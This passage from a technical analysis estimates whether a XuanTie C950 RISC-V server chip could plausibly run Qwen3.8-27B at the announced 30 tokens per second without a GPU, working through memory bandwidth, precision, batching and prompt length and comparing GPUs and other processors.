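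SiFive published its kernel library on GitHub that same month and invited outside contributions. If XuanTie did the same for the C950, outsiders could check which unit performs each step, and at what precision, before the first servers arrive.

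## What 30 tokens per second implies about the hardware

Running Qwen3.8-27B at 30 tokens per second normally requires reading between 400 and 1,700 gigabytes from memory every second, depending on how many bits each parameter takes up. A large server processor can manage the lower end of that range, so the speed is believable for a 4-bit copy of the model but hard to believe for a 16-bit one.

Alibaba hasn't published the C950's memory bandwidth or the numerical precision used for the August figures, so all the requirements here are estimates based on the model's size and the announced speeds. The 1.9-second wait for the first token is much less informative than the generation speed, because it could fit a prompt of 60 tokens or one of several thousand.

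### How much data each token needs

The estimate takes one multiplication:

bandwidth needed = data read per token × tokens per second

The cores have to read nearly all the parameters from main memory for each new token, because even the largest caches CNX Software lists for the C950 are far too small to hold them.

Alauda lists 27.78 billion parameters for the previous model, Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same architecture. Not all of them are used to generate text, because the total probably includes the parts that process images and predict extra tokens, and the model reads only one row per token from the table that turns tokens into numbers. Based on the dimensions on the model card, the model uses about 25.6 billion parameters to generate each token.

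| Precision | Data read per token | Bandwidth needed for 30 tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 51 to 56 GB | 1,540 to 1,680 GB/s |
| 8-bit | 26 to 31 GB | 770 to 930 GB/s |
| 4-bit | 14 to 19 GB | 410 to 570 GB/s |

The lower figures count only the 25.6 billion parameters, plus scale factors at 4 bits. The higher ones use the total memory that Unsloth recommends, which includes some working space, so they are a little too high. Actual 4-bit files fall in between. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8-27B → CMF*, a page of converted copies of the model, lists one at 14.3 GB. Another Hugging Face page gives 16.8 GB for the copy made for Ollama, a popular program for running models at home.

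Long conversations need more bandwidth, because the model also reads its attention cache for each token and updates the tables in its Gated DeltaNet layers. At the announced speed, this adds about 25 GB/s after 8,000 tokens and about 510 GB/s after 256,000 tokens. The larger figure would roughly double the bandwidth a 4-bit copy needs. The XuanTie team presumably used a much shorter conversation.

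Arithmetic is unlikely to be the limit. With one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, 30 tokens per second takes about 1.5 trillion operations per second. Even the lowest estimate for a 64-core C950 chip, 32 trillion, is about 20 times that. But the matrix units waste much of their capacity when they multiply only one vector at a time, so arithmetic could start to matter if the chip's capacity is near the lowest estimate.

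### What server memory can supply

Most current servers use DDR5 memory, connected to the processor through several parallel channels. A DDR5-6400 channel makes 6.4 billion 8-byte transfers per second, or 51.2 GB/s. Eight channels provide up to 410 GB/s, and twelve provide up to 614 GB/s.

Programs never get quite all of this bandwidth. *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU 2026 on AMD EPYC 9755 Processor* (2026) reports memory traffic of up to 808 GB/s in a benchmark that checks program code for errors. The system ran 512 threads, which means it had two of these 128-core processors, and 808 GB/s is about two thirds of the theoretical maximum for their 24 memory channels. Decoding should do better because it reads long stretches of memory in order. The table below assumes 80 per cent of the theoretical maximum.

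| Memory system | Peak | At 80 per cent | Data available per token | Copies it could run at 30 tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 channels of DDR5-6400 | 410 GB/s | 330 GB/s | 11 GB | 2-bit or a small 3-bit |
| 12 channels of DDR5-6400 | 614 GB/s | 490 GB/s | 16 GB | Smaller 4-bit copies |
| 12 channels of MRDIMM-8800 | 845 GB/s | 680 GB/s | 23 GB | 4-bit, perhaps 6-bit |
| Two processors, each with 12 channels of DDR5-6400 | 1,229 GB/s | 980 GB/s | 33 GB | 8-bit |
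| 16 channels of MRDIMM-12800 | 1,638 GB/s | 1,310 GB/s | 44 GB | 8-bit |

MRDIMMs are faster memory modules that read from two groups of chips at once. The last row roughly matches what AMD has announced for its "Venice" server processors, so it is at the top end of what anyone planned for 2026.

None of these systems could run a 16-bit copy at 30 tokens per second. Two or three stacks of high-bandwidth memory could support that speed, since they provide well over 2,000 GB/s and have room for the copy's 56 GB. But the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, which ITBear reported ran on the same hardware, would require more than 30 stacks even at 4 bits per parameter. If the report is right, the parameters were almost certainly in ordinary server memory.

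An 8-bit copy of the model could reach the announced speed, but only with two processors or very fast memory. A 4-bit copy needs only twelve channels of ordinary DDR5, which AMD's server processors already have, so it is the simplest explanation for that speed.

There is some evidence against this. XuanTie's 2024 introduction to its SHL library listed no 4-bit data types, so the team would have had to add support since then. Using fewer bits may also speed up decoding less than it shrinks the files. Hugging Face's page of converted copies reports that the 4-bit versions decode about 1.5 times as fast as the 8-bit one, although their files are about half the size. If a C950 machine had similar losses, it would need more bandwidth than the 4-bit estimate.

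Loss of accuracy would not have been a strong reason to avoid 4 bits. *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports that a mostly 4-bit copy scored 82.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 83.5 for the original. For the larger model, vLLM reports that a 4-bit copy did slightly better than an 8-bit one on two mathematics tests. That difference is probably chance, since removing information shouldn't improve a model, but the result suggests that the damage was small.

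Earlier XuanTie-based servers give some reason for caution about bandwidth. *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* found that even Sophgo's newer SG2044 had much less memory bandwidth than the x86 and Arm machines it was compared with.

Alibaba claims more than four times the C920's memory bandwidth, but that figure probably isn't for a whole chip. If it were, the natural baseline would be the SG2042, whose four channels of older memory provide about 102 GB/s. Four times that is about 410 GB/s, the same as eight channels of DDR5-6400, which would leave no margin for running a 4-bit copy of the model at 30 tokens per second.

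### How multi-token prediction or batching would change the estimate

The bandwidth estimate assumes that each pass through the model produces one token for one user. That assumption fails with multi-token prediction, which guesses several tokens and checks them together, and with batching, which handles several users' requests in the same pass.

Multi-token prediction raised the speed of Qwen3.8-27B from 48.7 to 76 tokens per second on an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card, according to Hugging Face's page of converted copies. A gain of that size would reduce the bandwidth needed by a little over a third, making twelve channels of DDR5-6400 just enough for the smallest 8-bit copies. With the larger 2.3-fold gain that ivanusto measured, the same memory would be comfortably fast enough for any 8-bit copy, but a 16-bit copy would still need faster memory.

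These gains depend on the text, as shown by test results on the Hugging Face page about Ollama's copy, which compare the same 16.8 GB file with guessing switched off and on. With guessing off, the speed was 11.78 tokens per second whatever the model was writing. If the XuanTie team used multi-token prediction, 30 tokens per second is the speed for its own test text, and other text could be noticeably slower.

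Batching could change the estimate even more. If the 30 tokens per second were the total for four users, each would get 7.5. The machine would then read the parameters 7.5 times per second, and even a 16-bit copy would need only about 400 GB/s. Total and per-user speeds can differ widely. For the larger Qwen3.8 model on Nvidia's B200 chips, Unsloth's guide lists about 20 tokens per second for generation and more than 120 for throughput, which usually means the total for all users.

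ITBear used "decode speed" for the 27-billion-parameter model but "throughput" for the larger one. The difference in wording is probably not significant, because the larger model's 7.2 tokens per second is already slow for one person, and few companies would advertise that speed if several people had to share it.

### The same calculation for the larger model

The two models can be compared without knowing the precision by multiplying the parameters used per token by the tokens generated per second. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B uses 95 billion parameters per token and runs at 7.2 tokens per second, which gives 684 billion parameters per second. For Qwen3.8-27B at 30 tokens per second, the figure is 768 billion if only the 25.6 billion parameters needed for text are counted, or 834 billion with Alauda's full total. The larger model's rate is 11 to 18 per cent lower.

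The rates agree closely even though the models differ almost ninetyfold in total size. We would expect this if both models ran on the same machine at the same precision and memory bandwidth limited their speed. If the team had used 4 bits for one model and 8 for the other, the rates should differ by a factor of about two.

The larger model should also be slightly less efficient. It has 92 layers instead of 64, so the cores have to wait for each other more often per token. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which the feed-forward networks are split into many pieces called experts. LMSYS reports that each token uses 10 of 512 experts, so the cores have to fetch parameters from scattered places in memory.

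Comparing the two models also helps check whether the speeds came from batching, because the larger one uses experts. Four users of the smaller model can share one reading of its parameters, while those of the larger model share much less because they mostly need different experts. Based on the published totals, about 49 billion of the larger model's 95 billion active parameters are the same for every token, and the other 46 billion belong to the chosen experts. If the experts for four tokens are chosen independently, the machine has to read about 227 billion parameters in total.

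If both announced speeds were totals for four users, the machine would have read about 190 billion parameters per second with the smaller model and 410 billion with the larger one. These rates are no longer close, so the announced speeds look more like speeds for a single user.

The same argument counts against multi-token prediction, though less strongly, because the guessed tokens may also need different experts. In *AMD AI MAX+395 跑 QWEN3.5-122B-A10B-MTP-Q4 实测*, dark-athena (2026) found that multi-token prediction raised the speed of an earlier mixture-of-experts Qwen model by 53 per cent, from 21.66 to 33.15 tokens per second. The gain for Qwen3.8-27B on the RTX 5090 was almost the same, at 56 per cent. If the XuanTie team used the feature for both models and the gains were this similar, the two rates would still agree.

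The agreement also doesn't help determine the precision, because two 4-bit copies would agree just as well as two 8-bit copies, at half the bandwidth. The larger model's size is a better guide. Unsloth lists 4.9 terabytes for a 16-bit copy and 2.6 terabytes for an 8-bit one. Twelve memory modules of 128 GB each, a common size for servers, would hold about 1.5 terabytes, enough for a 4-bit copy but not an 8-bit one.

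The agreement also doesn't show that anyone measured the speeds. An engineer who assumed a memory bandwidth and divided it by the size of each model would get two rates that agree, probably more closely than these do. The gap of 11 to 18 per cent is therefore slight evidence for a real measurement or a detailed simulation over such an estimate.

Outsiders will be able to test the pattern on other models. At the March launch, 环球网 reported that Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek V3 ran smoothly, but gave no speeds. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 22 billion parameters per token, so at 684 to 834 billion parameters per second it should generate 31 to 38 tokens per second on the same machine. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and should generate 18 to 23 tokens per second. Much lower speeds would suggest that the XuanTie team had tuned its software for Qwen3.8, or that the August figures were overstated.

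### What the 1.9 seconds could mean

The wait for the first token depends much more on arithmetic speed than on memory speed, because the processor reads the parameters only once for the whole prompt. At the announced decode speed, that read takes about a thirtieth of a second, a tiny part of the 1.9-second wait.

Each prompt token needs about two operations per parameter, so the longest prompt that fits in a given time is:

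prompt tokens = operations per second × seconds ÷ (2 × parameters)

A 64-core chip with one matrix unit per core, each performing 8 trillion operations per second (8 TOPS), would have a total of 512 TOPS. Running a model with 27.8 billion parameters, it could process a prompt of about 17,500 tokens, or some 13,000 English words, in 1.9 seconds.

It would get that far only if every matrix unit were busy the whole time. In practice, the units wait for data and for each other, and the vector unit has to do its part of the calculation between multiplications. If the matrix units were busy a third of the time, which would be respectable for new software, the prompt would be about 5,800 tokens long.

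The number of matrix units is also unknown, as is the precision at which they reach 8 TOPS. With 8-bit numbers, the possibilities include:

| Matrix units in a 64-core chip | Total speed | Longest prompt in 1.9 seconds, full use | One-third use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per core, 8 TOPS at 16 bits | 1,024 TOPS | 35,000 tokens | 11,700 tokens |
| One per core, 8 TOPS at 8 bits | 512 TOPS | 17,500 tokens | 5,800 tokens |
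| One per cluster, 8 TOPS at 8 bits | 64 TOPS | 2,200 tokens | 730 tokens |
| One per cluster, 8 TOPS at 4 bits | 32 TOPS | 1,100 tokens | 360 tokens |

These are upper limits on what the hardware could do, and the XuanTie team may have used a much shorter prompt. The decode speed gives a rough lower limit. A machine that writes 30 tokens per second should be able to read a prompt at least that fast, since it could process the prompt one token at a time. In 1.9 seconds it would read 57 tokens. With an even shorter prompt, most of the wait would have to come from something other than the model's calculations, such as starting the software.

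The difference matters a great deal for programming, where a prompt often includes instructions and several files of code. If the team's test prompt had 5,800 tokens, a first token within 1.9 seconds means the machine processes about 3,000 prompt tokens per second, and a programmer who sends a 10,000-token prompt would wait a little over three seconds. If the test prompt had 100 tokens, the same 1.9 seconds means the machine processes only 53 per second, and the programmer would wait more than three minutes.

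The larger model's wait of 8.5 seconds doesn't show whether the prompt was short or long. That model uses about 3.7 times as many parameters per token, so the arithmetic for the same prompt should take around 7 seconds. With a prompt of a few hundred tokens, the machine would also have to read nearly all the experts. Reading 2.4 trillion parameters at 684 billion per second takes 3.5 seconds, but the machine can do some of that reading while it calculates. A wait of 8.5 seconds is therefore reasonable if both tests used the same prompt.

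### The missing test conditions

Reports of the August announcement left out most of the conditions that engineers normally give with such figures.

| Not stated in the reports | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Precision | Changes the bandwidth needed by a factor of about four, and may reduce accuracy |
| Memory type, speed and number of channels | Set the limit on decode speed |
| Speculative decoding, such as multi-token prediction | Could account for a third to more than half of the 30 tokens per second |
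| Batch size | Determines whether one user gets all 30 tokens per second |
| Prompt length | Determines whether 1.9 seconds is fast or slow |
| Power | Determines the running cost: at 300 watts, each token would take 10 joules |

Later coverage doesn't appear to have filled these gaps. 钟's article of 20 August added no test conditions. 网易's October account of Meng Jianyi's speech gave the 2027 server forecast as its C950 news.

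Until those servers arrive, the precision and the prompt length are the most useful details Alibaba could release. The team must already know both, and neither would reveal anything about an unreleased server.

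## Speed and cost against GPUs and other processors

At 30 tokens per second for a single user, the C950 would run Qwen3.8-27B about as fast as a mid-range gaming graphics card. It would be five times as fast as a small Apple desktop and probably about as fast as a recent AMD server processor without a GPU. But servers normally handle many users at once, and with 32 users a data-centre GPU could be 8 to 21 times as fast as a C950 chip. Costs can't be compared yet because no C950 system has a published price or power figure.

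### Measured speeds on other hardware

AMD published speeds for two of its products the day the model came out. Enthusiasts produced most of the other figures. Hugging Face's page of converted copies has figures for an Nvidia RTX 5090 and an Apple Mac mini, and *Qwen3.8-27B · INT8 W8A16 · BF16 MTP* reports tests of an 8-bit copy on two older Nvidia cards.

Other testers used Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B. Hessling ran it on an RTX 5090 in *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis*. *Qwen 3.6 27B Dense on a 5060 Ti* covers a much cheaper Nvidia card, and *Qwen3.6-27B AWQ 4-bit (native)* covers a pair of AMD cards. AMD (2026) also tested a server processor, the 128-core EPYC 9755, but only with 128 requests at once.

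| Hardware | Model | Precision | Users | Multi-token prediction | Tokens per second | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Qwen3.8 | 4-bit | 1 | No | 48.7 | Hugging Face |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Qwen3.8 | 4-bit | 1 | Yes | 76 | Hugging Face |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Qwen3.8 | 8-bit | 1 | No | 33.0 | Hugging Face |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Qwen3.6 | 5-bit | 1 | No | 52.1 | Hessling |
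| Two Nvidia RTX 3090s | Qwen3.8 | 8-bit | 1 | Yes | 42 to 70 | *Qwen3.8-27B · INT8 W8A16 · BF16 MTP* |
| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | Qwen3.6 | 4-bit or lower, to fit | Presumably 1 | No | 31 | *Qwen 3.6 27B Dense on a 5060 Ti* |
| AMD Radeon AI PRO R9700 | Qwen3.8 | Not stated | Presumably 1 | Yes | 51.8 | AMD |
| Two AMD Radeon AI PRO R9700s | Qwen3.6 | 4-bit | 1 | Not mentioned | 24.1 | *Qwen3.6-27B AWQ 4-bit (native)* |
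| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | Qwen3.8 | Not stated | Presumably 1 | Yes | 24.5 | AMD |
| Apple M4 Mac mini | Qwen3.8 | 4-bit | 1 | No | 5.8 | Hugging Face |
| AMD EPYC 9755, no GPU | Qwen3.6 | 8-bit | 128 | No | About 87 in total | Calculated from AMD |
| XuanTie C950, 64 cores | Qwen3.8 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 30 | XuanTie team, via ITBear |

The closest match to the C950 is the RTX 5060 Ti, which Nvidia launched at $429 in 2025. Its memory bandwidth is 448 GB/s, within the 410 to 570 GB/s that a 4-bit copy of the model should need for 30 tokens per second. This supports that estimate and makes the C950's announced speed more believable for a server with similar bandwidth.

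AMD's two figures depend on multi-token prediction. Without it, the Ryzen chip's memory bandwidth of 256 GB/s would allow at most 18 tokens per second with even the smallest 4-bit copy of the model, and the R9700's 640 GB/s would allow at most 46. Both published speeds exceed these limits. AMD disclosed that it had switched the feature on and how many tokens the model predicted ahead each time. The C950 is only slightly faster than a Ryzen mini PC if the XuanTie team also used the feature, but probably more than twice as fast if it didn't.

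The feature doesn't always help, though. On the RTX 5060 Ti it made the model 42 per cent slower. On the RTX 5090 it raised the speed on a programming prompt from 45.7 to 56.5 tokens per second, but did not speed up an essay.

Software also makes a large difference. Hessling's 5-bit copy ran slightly faster on the RTX 5090 than Hugging Face's 4-bit one, although the card had to read more data for each token. The two R9700s slowed from 24.1 to 9.8 tokens per second as the conversation grew to 131,072 tokens. An attention cache of that length takes up about 4.3 GB at 8 bits per number, so reading it explains a slowdown of only about a quarter. The rest probably comes from inefficient attention code. New software for the C950 could easily have the same weakness, and a test with a short conversation wouldn't reveal it.

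The C950 takes 1.9 seconds to produce its first token. As a rough comparison, the two RTX 3090s could read a prompt of about 3,200 tokens in that time, the EPYC about 980 and the Mac mini about 40.

### A server processor without a GPU

The EPYC 9755 is the fairest comparison for the C950 because both are server CPUs that use ordinary memory. AMD tested the EPYC with 128 requests, each with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply. The published result of 260 tokens per second counts both prompt and reply tokens, so it is much higher than the speed at which the model wrote its replies.

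AMD also published the speed for prompts alone, 518 tokens per second, which makes it possible to separate the two:

- The whole job has 81,920 tokens and takes 315 seconds at 260 tokens per second.
- The prompts contain 65,536 of those tokens and take 127 seconds.
- That leaves 188 seconds for 16,384 answer tokens, or 87 per second.

Each of the 128 users therefore gets about 0.7 tokens per second, roughly one word every two seconds.

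AMD's post does not include a single-user speed for this model. AMD's processor has twelve memory channels, which with DDR5-6400 would supply about 490 GB/s in practice, so it should generate 16 to 19 tokens per second with an 8-bit copy of the model and 26 to 35 with a 4-bit copy. The C950's 30 tokens per second would therefore be ordinary for a server CPU of this class, though still impressive for RISC-V.

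Intel's Xeon 6980P is closer to the C950 in design because each core has a matrix unit. In 2025 tests that Intel chose and ran on smaller models, the Xeon was up to 2.8 times as fast as the EPYC 9755. The Xeon can use faster memory, which could by itself make it nearly 1.4 times as fast.

A 192-core EPYC did no better in the same tests, so more cores evidently don't guarantee faster answers. Even with the smallest groups of requests Intel measured, the EPYC took longer than Intel's limit of 100 milliseconds per token.

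By 2027 the C950 will also face newer competitors, such as AMD's "Venice" server processors, which have up to 256 cores according to AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026). With the fastest memory it supports, a Venice processor running a 4-bit copy of the model should generate roughly 70 to 90 tokens per second for one user, two to three times the C950's announced speed.

### What changes with 32 users

With batching, a machine can read the parameters once for all 32 users, as long as its arithmetic is fast enough to keep up.

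A 4-bit copy of the model takes 16 GB, and each user with a 1,000-token conversation adds about 0.37 GB of private data, mostly the tables in the Gated DeltaNet layers. Generating one token for one user therefore requires 16.4 GB of memory traffic. Generating one token for each of 32 users requires 524 GB if they are served one after another, but only about 28 GB (16 + 32 × 0.37) if they are served together.

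The arithmetic still grows in proportion to the number of users, because every token needs about 51 billion operations. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU with 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth, can do about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. One user would use little more than 1 per cent of that capacity. With 32 users, generating one token for each takes under 2 milliseconds of arithmetic, compared with 7 milliseconds of memory traffic.

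The C950's result depends on how many matrix units a 64-core chip has. The table is based on the assumptions that the H200 reaches 80 per cent of its peak bandwidth, and that the C950 chip gets 490 GB/s from its memory and keeps its matrix units busy a third of the time.

| Estimated tokens per second | One user | 32 users, each | 32 users, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 230 | 138 | 4,400 |
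| C950 chip with one matrix unit per core (512 TOPS) | 30 | 18 | 560 |
| C950 chip with the lowest estimate (32 TOPS) | 30 | 6.5 | 210 |

Real software would fall short of these estimates, but the estimates show why the August figure is a poor guide to a server's capacity. The two possible C950 chips would be equally fast with one user, but one would be almost three times as fast as the other with 32. The H200 would be about 8 times as fast as either chip with one user, and up to 21 times as fast with 32.

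Lenovo Press' *Power-Efficient LLM Inference with Intel Xeon 6 Processors* shows the effect on CPUs running a smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B. As the number of users rose from 1 to 128, each user received tokens more slowly and waited longer for the first one.

The EPYC test shows how much speed a processor can lose without suitable software. With 128 users, the processor read the parameters less than once per second, so memory bandwidth was not limiting its speed. It did about 4.5 trillion operations per second while writing answers, compared with 26 trillion while reading prompts. AMD says its new library doesn't yet speed up the writing stage, which uses older, generic code instead. The published figures support this, since the writing speed calculated from them is almost the same with and without the library.

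A C950 chip with good matrix software could therefore beat AMD's result with many users, even on the lowest estimate. But AMD plans to speed up the writing stage, so this advantage might not last until C950 servers arrive.

### RISC-V machines people can already use

Existing RISC-V hardware is far behind what the XuanTie team announced. The most relevant chip is Sophgo's SG2044, which has 64 XuanTie C920v2 cores. In 2025, Brown compared it with three older server processors: a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742, a 26-core Intel Xeon and a 32-core Arm chip.

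The SG2044 did best on a purely arithmetic test, where it was about as fast per core as the Intel chip. On three larger programs that imitate fluid simulations, the EPYC was 2.6 to 4 times as fast with 16 cores in use on each chip, and about twice as fast with all 64. The EPYC dates from 2019, so even the smaller gap is not a strong result for the SG2044.

Brown also found that compilers can make poor use of the vector unit. One program ran almost three times slower on a single core with vector instructions than without them.

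Memory bandwidth gives a rough estimate of how fast the SG2044 could run Qwen3.8-27B. Brown measured more than three times as much bandwidth on the SG2044 as on the SG2042, whose theoretical maximum is 102 GB/s. If the SG2042 reaches 80 per cent of that maximum, which is a generous assumption, the SG2044 could generate about 13 to 17 tokens per second with a 4-bit copy of the model. Reading prompts would be a bigger problem because the SG2044 has no matrix units. Even at full vector speed, it would probably take about 10 seconds to read 1,000 tokens.

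Two studies from August 2026 add comparisons with newer x86 processors. *Performance Evaluation of Fast Fourier Transforms on Emerging RISC-V Hardware* found that the SG2044's core ran at about 15 per cent of the speed of an AMD Zen 5 core, and that the X100 core in SpacemiT's K3 did much the same. The researchers had capped the AMD core at 2.6 GHz, about half its top speed. They also wrote a new Fourier transform library that ran three times as fast as the standard one when using all 64 SG2044 cores, so some of RISC-V's disadvantage comes from a lack of well-tuned software.

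Henriksen and colleagues ran programs written in Chapel on the older SG2042 and on four servers with two processors each. In one test, the machines searched for ways to place 19 queens on a 19-by-19 chessboard so that none attacks another. The last column shows each machine's time multiplied by its processors' rated power.

| Machine | Listed price | Rated power | Time | Energy at rated power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
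| SG2042, 64 cores | $2,200 | 120 W | 49.3 s | 5.9 kJ |
| Two Intel Ice Lake Xeons, 64 cores | $7,990, processors only | 410 W | 49.2 s | 20.2 kJ |
| Two AMD Zen 3 EPYCs, 128 cores | $15,780, processors only | 560 W | 16.7 s | 9.4 kJ |
| Two Intel Granite Rapids Xeons, 256 cores | $27,910, processors only | 1,000 W | 7.2 s | 7.2 kJ |
| Two Nvidia Grace CPUs, 144 cores | $38,400, whole system | 500 W | 8.4 s | 4.2 kJ |

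The SG2042 does remarkably well on the chessboard search for a cheap chip, matching the two Ice Lake processors at less than a third of their rated power, though actual power use can differ a lot from the rating. But the search makes little use of vector arithmetic. On a test that does, drawing a fractal called the Mandelbrot set, the newest Intel and Nvidia machines were far ahead. The compiler used in the tests couldn't use the SG2042's vector unit at all, because the unit follows an early draft of the RISC-V standard. Running a language model is more like the Mandelbrot test, because it also relies on vector arithmetic.

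#### The SpacemiT K3

SpacemiT's K3 is a small, cheap RISC-V chip with AI hardware. It has eight general-purpose X100 cores and eight A100 cores, which have wider vectors and matrix instructions and are unrelated to Nvidia's A100 GPU. TweakTown's *Sipeed's new K3 RISC-V SBCs can run 30B-parameter LLMs* reports boards from $299 and a power rating of 15 to 25 watts. Notebookcheck lists a pre-order price of $300 for the Milk-V Jupiter 2, a mini PC with the same chip.

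The SpacemiT K3 is advertised as generating more than 10 tokens per second with a 30-billion-parameter model. That is a third of the C950's speed, for a tiny fraction of the price of a server. In *The MilkV Jupiter 2/SpacemiT K3*, Carmo (2026) tested the claim for almost three weeks on a 32 GB machine that a supplier provided free. He found a practical limit of "an *effective* 3B", presumably 3 billion parameters per token. The advertised model is therefore probably a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token.

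At 10 tokens per second, a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token requires the K3 to process 30 billion parameters per second. At that rate, the K3 would generate just over one token per second with Qwen3.8-27B, which uses about 25.6 billion parameters per token. The C950's announced speed is about 25 times that.

Performance on the K3 also depends heavily on software support for its matrix instructions. *Benchmarking llama.cpp on SpacemiT K3* (Verachten, 2026) tested llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. The standard version ran 2.3 times as fast on the X100 cores as on SpacemiT's previous chip, but a single A100 core, the type meant for AI, processed prompts 34 times slower. SpacemiT supplies its own version of the program that supports its matrix instructions, and C950 owners would similarly depend on XuanTie for such support.

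### Price and power

Alibaba has claimed specific speeds for the C950 and a large improvement over its own C920. In the reports of the August announcement, Alibaba does not claim that the C950 is faster, cheaper or more energy-efficient than a GPU. The reports also give no speed for serving many users at once.

Two simple formulas would settle the question of cost:

energy per token = power ÷ tokens per second

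cost per token = (hardware cost per second + power × electricity price) ÷ tokens per second

Only the speed is available for the C950. The hardware cost is especially hard to guess because Alibaba sells a design rather than finished chips. A server's price would include the licence fee, the customer's engineering, masks, manufacturing and memory. The fixed costs per chip would be far higher for a customer that makes 5,000 chips than for one that makes 500,000.

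Nvidia rates the RTX 5090, for example, at 575 watts and launched it at $1,999. At 48.7 tokens per second, the card takes about 5.7 hours to write a million tokens. That uses up to 3.3 kilowatt-hours, or about 49 cents of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the card runs constantly for three years, its purchase price adds another 43 cents per million tokens. The rest of the computer would cost extra, but batching would make each token much cheaper.

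The RTX 5060 Ti generates text at almost the same speed as the C950 and is rated at 180 watts, or about 5.8 joules per token. To match that at 30 tokens per second, a C950 and its memory could use no more than about 175 watts. This is conceivable, since the older SG2042 is rated at 120 watts for 64 slower cores without matrix units, but it would be difficult with 64 cores at 3.2 GHz and twelve channels of memory. The graphics card also needs a host computer, which makes the comparison slightly more favorable to the C950, and a company that needs a CPU server anyway may care more about the extra power and cost of running a model on it.

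## What "natively", "locally", "without a GPU" and "first" mean here

"Without a GPU" fairly describes how the C950 runs Qwen3.8-27B. "Natively" is probably accurate too but adds little, because software for running language models is normally compiled for each kind of processor. Whether the model runs "locally" depends on where a future C950 server is located and who controls it. The claim to be "first" is true only if it is read narrowly.

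### "Natively"

A program runs natively if it consists of instructions that the processor can carry out directly. Programmers usually write source code, which a compiler turns into instructions for a particular kind of processor. The line `total = total + price` might become `add x5, x5, x6` on a RISC-V processor and `add rax, rbx` on an Intel one.

Someone who has only the Intel version of a program can still run it on a RISC-V processor in two ways.

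**Emulation** handles one Intel instruction at a time. The emulator keeps the contents of the Intel registers in ordinary memory. For the addition above, it reads the instruction, identifies it as an addition, fetches the two numbers, adds them and stores the result. One Intel instruction can easily take ten or more RISC-V instructions.

**Binary translation** converts a whole stretch of Intel instructions into RISC-V instructions and keeps the result for reuse. This is much faster for code that repeats, but it still adds overhead. For example, an Intel addition also records, in a special register that RISC-V doesn't have, whether the result was zero. The translator has to add instructions wherever the program might check this later. Apple's Rosetta 2 uses binary translation to run old Intel Mac programs on Apple's own chips.

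Whether software runs "natively" matters much less for a language model than for an accounting program sold only for Intel processors. The model's parameters are data, so the same file can work on very different processors. For instance, Hugging Face's page of converted copies offers Qwen3.8-27B as a single file and lists speeds for both an Nvidia card and an Apple Mac mini. Only the program that does the calculations has to match the processor, and anyone can compile the popular open-source ones.

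The XuanTie team would also have had little reason to use an Intel version, which would run more slowly and contain no instructions for XuanTie's matrix unit.

"Natively" is harder to apply to a program that uses one company's additions to RISC-V. In *V-Seek*, Poveda Rodrigo, Ahmdi and colleagues (2025) ran language models on Sophgo's SG2042, the 64-core chip with older XuanTie cores. They compiled the main calculations with XuanTie's own version of the GCC compiler, because no other compiler supported the chip's vector unit. That version was too old to compile the rest of llama.cpp, the program that ran the models, so they used a standard compiler for it. Everything ran natively on the SG2042, but the vector code would not work on a chip that follows the final RISC-V vector standard.

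In the same way, a program that uses XuanTie's matrix instructions is native to the C950 but not to every RISC-V processor. 虎嗅网's *英伟达Vera CPU即将进入中国客户下单系统，中国RISC-V高性能计算迎战* (2026) describes a 40-core Chinese server processor whose maker avoids this problem by using no custom instructions.

"Natively" also had a looser meaning at the March launch. 李 reported that the C950 "natively supports" confidential computing, a security feature that protects data while a program is using it. Nobody would emulate that feature, so "natively" there just means "built in". TMTPost's *Alibaba's DAMO Academy Unveils New CPU With Native Support for Large Model* (2026) probably uses "native support" the same way. The August articles are more specific. 钟 explicitly ruled out an emulation layer and binary translation.

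### "Without a GPU"

A model runs without a GPU if no graphics processor takes part in the calculation, even if the machine has one. The V-Seek tests are a clear case, because the SG2042's ordinary cores and their vector units did all the calculation. SpacemiT's K3, the small RISC-V chip that Carmo tested, has a GPU for graphics and video, but his language models ran on the RISC-V cores.

The C950's matrix unit makes the chip harder to classify. If that unit is a separate AI processor, "without a GPU" is true but misleading. The table compares the unit with the matrix hardware in Intel and Arm processors and with the Rockchip RK1828, which contains a neural processor (NPU), a processor built for AI arithmetic.

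| Test | Intel's AMX | Arm's SME | C950 matrix unit | RK1828 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose instructions drive it? | The CPU's | The CPU's | The CPU's, including XuanTie's additions | Its own |
| Whose memory does it use? | The CPU's | The CPU's | The CPU's | Its own 5 GB |
| Does it need a driver? | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Can it be left out? | Yes, when a company designs the chip | Yes, when a company designs the chip | Yes, when a company designs the chip | Yes, even from a finished machine |

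AMX gives an Intel core eight extra registers, each holding a block of numbers of up to 1 kilobyte. A program can load two blocks, multiply them and carry on with ordinary instructions. Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension (SME) works similarly but collects results in one large square array. XuanTie's matrix instructions can also be mixed with a program's ordinary ones. For the RK1828, a developer must first convert the model into a special pair of files, according to Forlinx's *RK1820/RK1828 AI Accelerator Development Guide*.

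This test doesn't depend on whether the C950 has one matrix unit per core or one per cluster. On Apple's M4, the cores in a cluster share one SME unit, which is still part of the CPU.

The C950's matrix unit reads the model directly from the CPU's memory. With the RK1828, the host computer sends data over a cable or circuit-board connection to memory inside the accelerator.

A driver is the software through which an operating system controls a separate device. Developers following Forlinx's guide have to install one before the host can use the RK1828. AMX needs only some support in the operating system, which has to save the extra registers when it switches between programs. The C950 should work like AMX, though XuanTie may have added restrictions.

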